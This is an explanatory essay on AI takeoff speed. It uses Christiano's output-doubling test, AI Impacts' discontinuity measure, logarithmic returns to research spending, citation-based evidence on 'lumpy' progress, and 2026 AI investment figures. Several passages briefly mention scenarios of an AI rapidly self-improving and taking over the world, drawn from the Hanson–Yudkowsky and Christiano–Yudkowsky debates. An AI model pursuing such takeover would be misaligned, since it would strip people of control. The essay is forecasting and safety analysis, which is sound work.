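# Sudden AI capability gains in neglected research areas, and what they imply for takeoff speed

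## What do takeoff speed, discontinuity and neglect mean?

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Forecasters disagree about how abrupt takeoff will be, partly because they disagree about progress in single research areas. AI performance on a task sometimes improves suddenly after a large laboratory takes up a problem that few people had worked on. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), expects such sudden gains in small, poorly funded fields, but he thinks AI is more likely to transform the world gradually than all at once. Whether these two expectations are compatible depends on the meaning of a few terms that people often use loosely.

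### AGI and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though precise definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can do most of the tasks people are paid for, across many fields, at least as well as people do them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured by ten equally weighted abilities. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

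Forecasts vary widely with the definition used. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposes a test of takeoff speed based on world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. The test doesn't require deciding when AGI has arrived.

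Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current economic growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is a little under 3% growth a year. In a slow takeoff, output would double in four years, growing about 19% a year, before speeding up further.

Suppose output grows by 3% in the first year and the growth rate rises by half every year, to 4.5%, then 6.75%, and so on. Output completes its first four-year doubling in the seventh year and first doubles within a single year in the tenth, so this takeoff is slow. Now suppose that, after a long spell at 3%, the growth rate quadruples every year, to 12%, 48% and 192%. Output grows by only about three quarters in the four years before the 192% year, so this takeoff is fast, even though growth had been visibly speeding up for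 two years beforehand.

Christiano was mainly concerned with what the world will look like before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Christiano argued that it is usually easier to build a somewhat worse version of a thing than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse AGI would still have enormous effects. On the slow view, weaker systems will already have transformed the economy by the time superintelligence arrives, while on the fast view the world may look fairly ordinary until shortly before. A slow takeoff therefore means that AI has larger effects earlier in its development.

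Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a fast takeoff, objected to this framing in 2021. He argued that superintelligence has no fixed arrival date from which both sides can count backwards, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from the present. The objection seems fair about dates, but it doesn't refute Christiano's point about the order of events.

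Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complained that newcomers take "slow" to mean that AGI is a long way off, and preferred the words "smooth" and "sharp". When AGI will arrive is a separate question, which forecasters discuss as "timelines". Raemon weakly expected a slow takeoff to finish sooner on average, because useful early systems would help to build later ones.

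Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* questions using world output at all. It focuses instead on the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how AI turns out. That point could come well before AI noticeably affects world output. Christiano's test remains the usual reference point, and anyone can check it afterwards, but it measures economic effects rather than danger.

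Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already debating takeoff speed in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky held that an AI able to redesign itself would get better at redesigning itself. In Hanson's summary of this view, a single computer could go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Hanson replied that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse in 1968, along with working hypertext, but never came close to displacing the rest of the industry. Christiano took up the gradualist side in 2018, with new arguments. In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued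 directly on a chat server, and the transcripts appeared late that year. The amount of earlier work in a field became a central issue in these exchanges. Neither position implies certainty, and the Astral Codex Ten essay reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Takeoff speed matters mainly because it affects how much warning people would get. In a slow takeoff, governments and developers could watch the economy change and test weaker systems before stronger ones existed. In a fast takeoff, most people might still expect transformative AI to be thirty years away when it began, and safety methods would have to work on the first try.

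### Speed, jumps and changes in growth rate

A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. That rate can be high or low, so a field can have a large discontinuity after slow progress, or progress quickly for decades without one.

The research group AI Impacts has done the most to turn this into a measurement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A measure of performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and it took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula:

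size of discontinuity = (gain ÷ previous yearly rate) − years that passed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if worth at least 100. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an example of a smaller jump, in which computer chess made a little over five years of progress at once in 2007.

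Two imaginary fields set beside the worked example show what the formula picks out. All three start at 600 units.

| What happens | Rate before | Level five years later | Gain in years at the old rate | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sudden advance | 2 a year | 800 | 100 | 95 years |
| Fast, steady progress | 40 a year | 800 | 5 | none |
| Rate rises to 10 a year | 2 a year | 650 | 25 | 20 years, if nobody measured in between |

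The field with the sudden advance and the field with steady progress end at the same level, but only the sudden advance would have surprised someone extending the trend. The bottom row shows a change in growth rate, where progress becomes faster from some date on without a jump in level. Someone who measured that field every year would find it 10 units up after the first year. That is five years of progress at the old rate, which puts the field four years ahead of the trend, too small a lead for AI Impacts to report. After two surprising measurements in a row, the group would generally start a new trend at the faster rate. The 20-year figure comes entirely from the gap in the record, so patchy data can make a change in growth rate look like a jump.

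A discontinuity can coincide with a change in the rate of progress. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance) by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. AI Impacts found that the yearly rise in the record went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin around the same time. The yearly rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour soon after the first jet-propelled car, but the record shows no discontinuity of more than ten years of progress against a single straight trend line.

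The measure has weaknesses that matter for small fields. Its result depends on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that steepens faster. AI Impacts therefore reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, and does not score a data point with fewer than two before it. A field with few workers tends to produce few data points, so jumps are hard to establish in the fields where people most expect them. The measure also doesn't count catching up after a standstill. If a quantity that used to rise by 2 units a year stays flat for fifty years and then gains 100 units at once, the formula gives zero.

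A fast takeoff and a discontinuity can also occur separately. AI Impacts points out that a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little quicker than the one before, though the effect on people living through it could be much the same. The economy whose growth rate quadruples every year is an example of a fast takeoff without a single large leap in technology. Conversely, AI could leap ahead in one small field without visibly changing world output, so one such leap does not make a takeoff fast.

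### Neglected fields

A neglected field is a research area whose past spending, staff and computing power are small compared with what could soon be put into it. If a field has received $2 million a year for twenty years, its cumulative investment, meaning all the money spent on it to date, is $40 million. A laboratory that then spent $200 million on it would be investing five times as much as all previous funders combined. The same project would add only 1% to the cumulative investment in a field that had already received $20 billion.

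Neglect depends on how much effort goes into building the machines, not on how important the subject is. People had taken the board game Go seriously for centuries, but as Christiano remarked in 2021, very little investment had gone into making computers play it better. Similarly, mathematics and medicine are vast professions, but the research area that tries to automate part of either can be tiny. An area can also have plenty of one of the three inputs and little of another. A subject with hundreds of academics and no large computers is well staffed but short of computing power, and a laboratory with a big data centre could end that shortage overnight.

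Neglect compares a field's own funding with the money that could soon arrive, so a field can become more neglected even if nothing inside it changes. If the largest AI developers' budgets grow tenfold and the field's funding stays flat, the gap widens tenfold. The size of the gap also depends on how one defines the field, since a new method may have received almost no money even though the industry around it is rich.

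A neglected field will not necessarily jump. It may be small because it is hard or because earlier researchers found nothing, in which case a lot of new money may produce little progress. Calling a field neglected because it later jumped would be circular, so the label has to be based on inputs, which a forecaster can look up beforehand. Neglect also fades quickly. Once the laboratory has spent its $200 million, the field's total spending is $240 million, and a second project of the same size would less than double it.

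## Why would progress jump in a field that has had little investment?

Progress in a neglected field can jump because easy improvements have not yet been made, because the field's budget can multiply very quickly, or because the field makes so few discoveries that a single large one can account for most of a year's progress. Progress can also seem to jump when a laboratory works in private for years and then publishes everything at once. A forecaster can often see a budget multiplying, but is unlikely to predict when a lucky discovery will come.

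### Cheap improvements and sudden money

Improvements to a technology differ enormously in cost. Suppose a field has 30 problems whose solutions would be equally useful, and ten cost about $100,000 each to solve, ten cost $1 million each and ten cost $10 million each. Researchers who start with the cheapest problems get ten solutions for the first $1 million, ten more for the next $10 million and ten more for the next $100 million. Each tenfold increase in spending buys the same amount of progress. In a field that has already received $100 billion, the remaining problems may cost billions each, so $100 million wouldn't solve even one.

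Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a general rule from this picture, the "law of logarithmic returns". Performance rises with the logarithm of cumulative investment:

performance = a + b × log(cumulative investment)

The constant *a* sets the starting level, and *b* sets how much progress each doubling of the total adds. The rule doesn't depend much on how researchers choose their problems. Cotton-Barratt compared researchers who take the easiest problem first, those who know which problems give the best value, and those who know nothing and work on everything in parallel. All of them get roughly logarithmic returns through the middle of a field's life. In one spreadsheet example of parallel work, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, an extra unit of spending produced about a quarter as much progress after 1,000 units as after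 200, compared with a fifth under the strict logarithmic rule.

Take a field that has spent $10 million so far and spends $1 million a year. An ordinary year brings the total to $11 million, a rise of 10%. If a large laboratory instead spends $100 million in one year, the total reaches $110 million, 11 times what it was. The progress in that year, counted in ordinary years, is

log(11) ÷ log(1.1) ≈ 25

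so the laboratory buys about 25 years of progress at the old rate. On AI Impacts' measure, which subtracts the year that passed, the discontinuity is 24 years. The constant b has dropped out, so the answer is the same for an easy field and a hard one.

If the same $100 million went to a field that has already received $100 billion and receives another $10 billion a year, total investment would rise by 0.1%, which would advance progress by about four days.

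| Spent so far | Usual yearly spending | New money in one year | Progress, at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | $10 million | 7 years |
| $10 million | $1 million | $100 million | 25 years |
| $10 million | $1 million | $1 billion | 48 years |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | 4 days |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | 7 years |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 25 years |

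In the formula, progress depends on the ratio of new spending to past spending, so $1 trillion would push the large field forward exactly as far as $100 million would push the small one. Jumps are rare in large fields because so much money is hard to find. One company could raise the small field's budget a thousandfold in a year, to $1 billion, but the same increase in the large field would take $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of world output. But we should expect something like a jump even in a well-funded industry if its spending multiplies several times within a few years.

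The 25-year figure compares the laboratory's project with a small field whose funding was going to grow anyway. Under logarithmic returns, progress continues "at the old rate" only if the field's total spending grows by the same percentage every year, here 10%. If its budget stayed at $1 million a year, the field would need a century to spend the same $100 million, and its progress would slow throughout.

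The jump also makes further progress more expensive. A second year at $100 million buys less than seven years of progress at the old rate. If the laboratory then loses interest and the budget falls back to $1 million, a year of work yields about as much progress as two and a half weeks did before the jump.

Money doesn't speed up every part of research equally. A company can redirect a data centre in a day, but training specialists and running clinical trials take much longer. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a large set of tasks that can't fully replace one another, so the slow tasks limit overall progress. In this model, if machines account for 30% of a field's research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by only 0.3%. If the model assumes that slow tasks are moderately limiting, making half the tasks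 instantaneous and leaving the rest unchanged would only double the rate of progress. A neglected field therefore jumps when new investment supplies what was scarce, so extra computing power won't do much for a field that was waiting for experiments.

Jones's model also allows research to become easier as a field advances, as it might after somebody builds a good instrument. In such a field, early funding would produce more progress than the logarithmic rule predicts.

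### Do real returns follow the curve?

The best-known evidence comes from large, mature industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in several industries. The density of transistors on computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a rise of about 7% a year over roughly four decades. Effort grew exponentially while the doublings arrived at a steady pace, which is the logarithmic pattern if performance is measured by the number of doublings rather than the number of transistors.

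Most of the argument that followed came from the choice of how to measure research productivity. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Bloom and colleagues would call that a decline in research productivity, because 1.5 bushels was 1.5% of the yield at the start and 1% at the end. Their critics see constant effort producing constant gains. Clancy found that both sides largely accept the data, which show that steady percentage growth has usually needed rising effort.

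Other critics say that most progress comes from inventing new technologies, which lets society move from exhausted fields to new ones where discoveries are easier. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for this with broader measures. Medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, yet each year of life saved has taken more and more clinical trials. Companies can switch to whatever technology pays best, but they have also needed more research to achieve the same percentage growth in sales. Young fields may well give quick returns, but there haven't been enough of them to stop average research productivity from falling.

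Cotton-Barratt collected further cases. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially, and inferred that returns are logarithmic. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. In manufacturing, each doubling of output tends to cut the cost of a product by a fixed percentage, which fits the rule if producers learn in proportion to how much they make and their improvements multiply together. Cotton-Barratt worked out the theory before coming across Rescher's data, which makes the agreement a little more impressive.

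But the rule is least reliable in young fields, and neglected fields are often young. Cotton-Barratt expects early returns to beat the logarithmic curve, and cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's comparison of the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The first-rate group grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square root in young ones. Counting people is a rough way to measure progress, but if performance did rise with the square root of cumulative investment, the $100 million in the small field would buy about 47 years of progress instead of 25. Theory can also give a curve other than the logarithm. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay on the returns to charitable spending, returns follow a power of the amount spent if cost-effectiveness has a Pareto distribution, in which a few opportunities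 are far more cost-effective than the rest.

The four-day estimate for the large field hardly changes under any of these curves, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a step of 0.1%. The estimate for the small field could easily be off by a factor of two. The model is therefore good at ruling out jumps from modest sums in well-funded fields, but much worse at predicting how large a jump would be in a neglected field.

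The chip industry's research effort grew by about 7% a year, so its record is weak evidence about what happens when a budget grows a hundredfold in one year. New teams that start simultaneously may duplicate one another's work, and some problems can't be solved until others are. Progress on a problem may also require a minimum budget. If nobody can build a useful prototype for less than $50 million, going from $1 million to $2 million achieves nothing. I expect the logarithmic rule to overestimate the progress of a rushed project and underestimate the progress of one that finally crosses such a threshold.

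### Few discoveries to average over

The logarithmic curve describes a smooth average, and a small field may have too few discoveries for an average to describe its progress well. Cotton-Barratt excluded the case where one discovery is far larger than the next biggest, because returns around it would be "sharply discontinuous".

An extreme case is a field with a single important problem. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers problems whose cost nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. Suppose each tenfold increase in total spending has a 20% chance of being the one that solves the problem. Then $100 million gives the small field roughly a one in five chance of a solution, and the large field less than one in ten thousand. The expected return is logarithmic, but people see either nothing or the whole solution at once.

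Most fields have more than one problem, and a simple model shows how quickly their luck evens out. Say a field makes n discoveries in an average year, arriving at random and independently of one another. Let c be the coefficient of variation of their sizes, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Then the typical variation in a year's progress, as a share of average yearly progress, is

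relative yearly variation = √((1 + c²) ÷ n)

The 1 comes from luck in how many discoveries arrive, and the c² from luck in how large they are. With c = 2, a field that makes five discoveries a year has a variation of 100%, so a year with double the usual progress is not unusual. The variation falls to 32% at 50 discoveries a year, 10% at 500, and about 3% at 5,000. In a 2021 debate about takeoff with Yudkowsky and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano likewise expected big jumps to become much rarer as a technology grows into an industry.

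This kind of luck produces bad years as well as good ones. It makes progress in a small field harder to predict but no faster on average, whereas a surge of money speeds progress up.

Averaging smooths progress less if discovery sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous discoveries are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If a discovery a hundred times larger is only a thousand times less common, for example, the standard deviation is infinite and the formula no longer applies. Going from five discoveries a year to 5,000 then reduces the typical variation about tenfold, instead of the 32-fold reduction the formula would give. With a slightly heavier tail, the same growth would reduce the variation by less than half, and one result could still account for a large part of a decade's progress in a field with thousands of discoveries a year.

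Independence matters just as much, and researchers in a crowded field are often not fully independent because they use the same chips, software and data. If the sizes of any two discoveries in the same year have a correlation of 1%, then with c = 2 the yearly variation never falls below 20%, however many people join the field.

Research is lumpy to the extent that its progress comes from a few large discoveries, which is hard to measure. Hanson (2018), in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, proposed counting citations, reasoning that bigger advances attract more of them. Hanson argued against the view that AI progress is exceptionally lumpy, pointing out that the spread of citations is remarkably similar across research fields. Hanson also read the literature as showing that most of the value in innovation lies in many small improvements. On this view, a single striking AI result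 should change estimates of lumpiness no more than one big earthquake changes estimates of earthquakes in general, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson went further, claiming that academic progress, as measured by citations, isn't lumpy in any field.

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, supplied data of the kind Hanson had in mind. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that 14 quite different fields fell on nearly the same curve. The curve was a lognormal, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. Its width implies a c of about 1.6, not far from the 2 in the example above. On such a curve, the top 1% of papers collect about 12% of the citations and the top 10% collect about 44%. This fits Hanson's view, since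 more than half of the citations go to the other 90% of papers.

Citation data also fit the idea that progress is jumpier in small fields. If the relative size of discoveries varies equally in all fields, the main difference is that small fields have fewer discoveries, so each tends to make up a larger share of the total. The most-cited of the 266 agricultural economics papers from 1999 took 2.3% of that field's citations, while the most-cited of 9,761 microbiology papers took 0.4%. Even 2.3% is a small share, but a neglected area of AI may have only a handful of papers a year that improve on the best performance so far, so one paper could account for much more of its progress.

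Later work made the pattern look less universal. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184 fields and included uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. If all fields had the same curve, about 10% of each field's papers would be in the top 10% overall after adjusting for field. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The disagreement shrank considerably when uncited papers were excluded. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, reports that a power law seems to fit the tail better than a lognormal does for institutions and journals. That finding isn't about individual discoveries, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the averaging formula.

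Hanson raised a more basic problem, which is that citations might follow the rank of an advance within its field instead of its size. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it doubled performance or improved it by 2%, and all fields would look equally lumpy even if they weren't. Hanson thought this unlikely, but it seems a serious worry because researchers generally cite the best method available, even when it is only slightly better than the alternatives.

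### Work done in private

Some jumps appear only in the public record, because a laboratory made steady progress without publishing it. Suppose the best published score on some task is 100 and rises by 2 points a year. A laboratory starts from the same 100, improves by 6 points a year and publishes nothing for three years. It then announces a score of 118, when the best published score is 106. Outsiders see a jump worth six years of progress at the usual pace, but the laboratory improved steadily at triple that pace, which is a change in growth rate and not a discontinuity.

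This kind of secrecy works better in a neglected field. In a crowded one, rivals would probably have published some of the same improvements, and the laboratory would have had good reason to announce early to avoid losing credit. With no rivals, it can wait until the result is impressive. A forecaster who knew how many people the laboratory had hired, or how much computing power it had set aside, might have seen the announcement coming even without any intermediate scores.

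### Do crowds make progress smooth, or does smooth progress draw crowds?

Small fields might also progress in jumps because subjects that offer only a few large improvements, which hardly anyone can find, attract few people. Fields grow when there are many small, profitable improvements to make, because ordinary competent people can then make a living from them. The historical record would look the same as under the averaging model, with jumps in small fields and steady progress in large ones, but hiring another thousand people wouldn't make a small field's progress steadier.

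The direction of causation matters most for forecasts about large fields. If having many researchers makes progress smooth, a large field is fairly unlikely to see a sudden jump. But if smooth progress attracts researchers, a field's size is evidence only about the improvements people have been finding lately, and a very large improvement could still be undiscovered.

The citation data give little sign that discoveries vary more in relative size in small fields than in large ones, as they should if the objection were right. Among the 14 fields that Radicchi and colleagues studied, the smallest and the largest tied for the narrowest spread, and anesthesiology, a mid-sized field, had the widest. Neuroimaging tripled in size between 1990 and 2004, but its spread was the same at the end as at the start.

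The larger sample shows a slight difference in the opposite direction. The ten fields with the most top papers in Waltman and colleagues' study averaged about 2,900 papers, and the ten with the fewest averaged about 4,500. But small fields are more likely to land at either extreme by chance, and both averages are below the average of about 6,300 for all fields. If citations do follow rank, none of these comparisons can detect a difference. So there is little evidence for the objection, but citations can't rule it out.

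A better test would use fields that grew for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a war or a rich patron's enthusiasm. If progress in those fields became steadier after the money arrived, the added researchers were probably the cause. Clancy also cites work by Chu and Evans showing that as scientific fields grow, newer papers displace the most-cited ones more slowly. Some of the steadiness of large fields could therefore come from good new ideas going unnoticed, which may delay large advances rather than rule them out.

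The objection weakens the returns model less than the averaging model, because the returns model compares a field only with its own past. Under the returns model, a field whose total spending rises 11-fold gets about 25 years of its usual progress, regardless of why the field was small. But if people avoided the field because it was hard, its usual progress may have been very slow. A program that had been gaining 0.1 points a year on a 100-point test would gain only 2.5 points.

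## If neglected fields can jump, why expect a slow takeoff?

Christiano expects that AI will no longer be neglected by the time it can transform the world. In the September 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, he split this view into two predictions. The first is that a technology is easier to improve when little money has gone into it. The second is that every technology relevant to AGI will attract enormous sums before it becomes decisive, until the supply of skilled people is the main limit on research.

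The case for a slow takeoff needs both predictions. Suppose AGI depends on a technique that has received $50 million in total, and a laboratory then spends $5 billion on it. AGI could then arrive as a jump in a neglected field. If the technique had already received $500 billion, the same $5 billion would barely advance it. But this assumes the returns prediction is correct. If heavily funded technologies jump as often as neglected ones, the size of the AI industry doesn't help predict how suddenly AGI will arrive.

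Christiano can expect jumps in small fields and still expect a slow takeoff. He accepted that progress may jump ahead by a few years when a large laboratory enters a field that a single programmer had been leading. But he thought that once companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, pulling far ahead of everyone else is hard, though still possible.

### Why the money should arrive early

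The funding prediction assumes that a slightly worse system comes first and is already very valuable. Suppose somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world. Christiano argued in 2018 that six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because its owners would earn enormous profits for those six months. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system. Profit-seeking investors should therefore increase spending in steps, long before anybody can build the most powerful system.

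Yudkowsky doubted that investors are so far-sighted, and pointed out that financial markets had been slow to react to Covid. A slightly worse system might also exist without persuading a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger one. And regulation might stop useful systems from earning much. Yudkowsky noted that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. Christiano replied that factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and computer hardware leave plenty of room for growth, and that the whole world was unlikely to block it.

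Investors have so far behaved much as Christiano expected. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. This is good evidence that investors will lend against future AI revenue, but weaker evidence that they would fund a technique nobody had yet seen work, because Anthropic already had a popular product.

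Today's systems are also very valuable, even though people expect much better ones. An August 2026 update from Epoch AI cites an estimate that the generative AI industry's annualized revenue was about $175 billion in June. In 2021, Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant, would start with revenue of less than $10 million a year and double it annually. At that rate, it would earn about $320 million a year by 2026, or 0.2% of the industry's revenue. Coding tools seem very likely to earn much more than that, and if so, their value has risen faster than Christiano expected. Faster growth supports the claim that weaker systems are valuable, but it also leaves less time between a useful system and a decisive one.

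Takeoff could still be fast even if AI attracts a lot of money early, because Christiano's test measures world output, and the AI industry's revenue is still less than 0.2% of that. Suppose AI first doubled world output within a single year in 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If it grows by an ordinary 3% in 2026, it would then have to grow by about 25% a year for three years. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy around 2030 therefore has good reason to expect a fast takeoff.

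### How sure is Christiano?

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. He gave odds of 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky expects, in which AI suddenly overwhelms everyone, and similar odds to several other strange futures, including one in which growth never takes off.

Christiano had chosen the threshold for a fast takeoff partly because it seemed faster than anything in history. A commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two comparable accelerations in estimates of world output from around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano admitted the mistake, but suspected that better data would show both accelerations to be more gradual. Estimates of output that far back are mostly estimates of population, so they are weak evidence either way.

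Some of the 30% comes from frictions, meaning anything that stops people from using what they already have. Christiano thought a fast takeoff very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. A late surge of money could have a similar effect. If AI that improves AI were as neglected as computer Go once was, investment in it could grow from a few individuals' time to $10 billion from Google within a few years.

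Christiano also said his expectations would become more like Yudkowsky's if cumulative research spending went from about $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. The industry would then be spending nine times as much in one year as in all previous years combined. Spending in a neglected field jumps in a similar way when a large laboratory enters it.

Under logarithmic returns, the size of the resulting jump depends on how fast the total had been growing:

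years of progress at the old rate = log(10) ÷ log(1 + previous yearly growth)

| Growth of total spending before the surge | Progress in the surge year, at the old rate | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 24 years | 23 years |
| 60% a year | 4.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 150% a year | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

A tenfold rise is a huge leap for an industry that had been growing slowly, but it equals less than five years of progress in one whose total spending already grows by 60% or more a year. That is short of the ten years AI Impacts requires to report a discontinuity. Such a rise could still be dangerous because the recent trend is already so fast. OpenAI released ChatGPT only about four years before the end of 2026, and if another four years of such progress happened in one, people would have very little time to react.

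### Is AI now too well funded to jump?

In the 2021 chat, Christiano guessed that roughly $10 billion a year went to AI research and about $100 billion to hardware research. He expected both to grow, with total investment eventually reaching trillions of dollars. These were offhand figures, and ten minutes earlier he had suggested perhaps $1 billion a year for the relevant technologies, so the starting point is uncertain by a factor of ten.

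Company accounts usually combine research spending with the cost of serving customers, so a comparable figure for 2026 has to be pieced together. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly another $10 billion in the third quarter, which suggests about $30 billion for the full year.

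Only some of this pays for research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, so research took 60%. If the same share holds for both companies in 2026, they will spend nearly $50 billion on computing power for research. Salaries and the research budgets of Google, Meta and the other developers could plausibly bring the industry's total research spending to around $100 billion, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

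AI research spending has therefore grown about tenfold since 2021 on Christiano's higher starting figure, or roughly 60% a year, and about a hundredfold on the lower one, or roughly 150% a year. If spending grows at a steady rate, cumulative investment grows at the same rate. When spending doubles every year, for example, each year's spending roughly equals everything spent before it, so the total doubles too. Cumulative investment takes five years to rise tenfold at 60% a year, and two and a half years at 150%. The increase Christiano worried about is therefore happening, but over several years instead of one.

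The industry has also passed the starting point of Christiano's condition. By these estimates, people will have spent between $170 billion and $270 billion on AI research by the end of 2026. Increasing that total tenfold in 2027 would take at least $1.5 trillion of new research spending, or 15 times the estimate for 2026.

Investment in data centres shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. It limits how much computing power researchers can get, though it isn't the same as research spending, because companies can use the same chips for experiments or for customers. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to make more than $720 billion of capital investments in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts all their capital spending over their whole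 history, including on warehouses, at more than $2 trillion. On those figures, their cumulative total will grow by about half in 2026.

The growth rates differ a good deal between companies and measures, but none is close to tenfold a year.

| What is growing | Growth in a year | Time to rise tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on computing power | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| OpenAI's spending on computing power | 3 times | 2.1 years |
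| The world's AI computing capacity | 2.6 times | 2.4 years |
| Capital spending of nine large cloud companies, 2026 | 2.1 times | 3.2 years |
| The same nine companies, forecast for 2027 | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from *The finances of AI*, and the figure for computing capacity from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The last two rows are estimates by the market researcher TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce expects the nine companies, four of them Chinese, to invest $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

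A single company can grow much faster than its industry. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times as much. If Anthropic had been the only serious developer, AI would have looked like a small field whose funding suddenly jumped. But several other companies were already spending billions, so much of Anthropic's growth was catching up with them or keeping pace.

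Spending on this scale is hard to multiply quickly. A tenfold rise in the nine companies' investment would bring it to about $9.6 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so that would pay for about 250 of them, and chips and electricity would probably run out long before the money did. Epoch AI also found that capital spending by five of the largest American cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders. Total investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI judges that it could grow faster only with dramatic changes in the economy.

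Christiano had made the same point in general terms: lulls are easier to produce than spurts because investment eventually gets too large to grow rapidly. TrendForce's forecast already implies slower growth in 2027. If growth in cumulative research spending slowed in the same way, from 2.1 times a year to 1.6 times, progress would slow by about a third under the logarithmic rule. Anyone who forecasts progress from funding should therefore take a slowdown at least as seriously as a jump.

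Large spending commitments also make surges easier to anticipate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone has promised to spend $518 billion over the next ten years. A project that needs new power supplies and years of chip orders is hard to hide, but outsiders could easily miss a ten-person team that receives $5 million.

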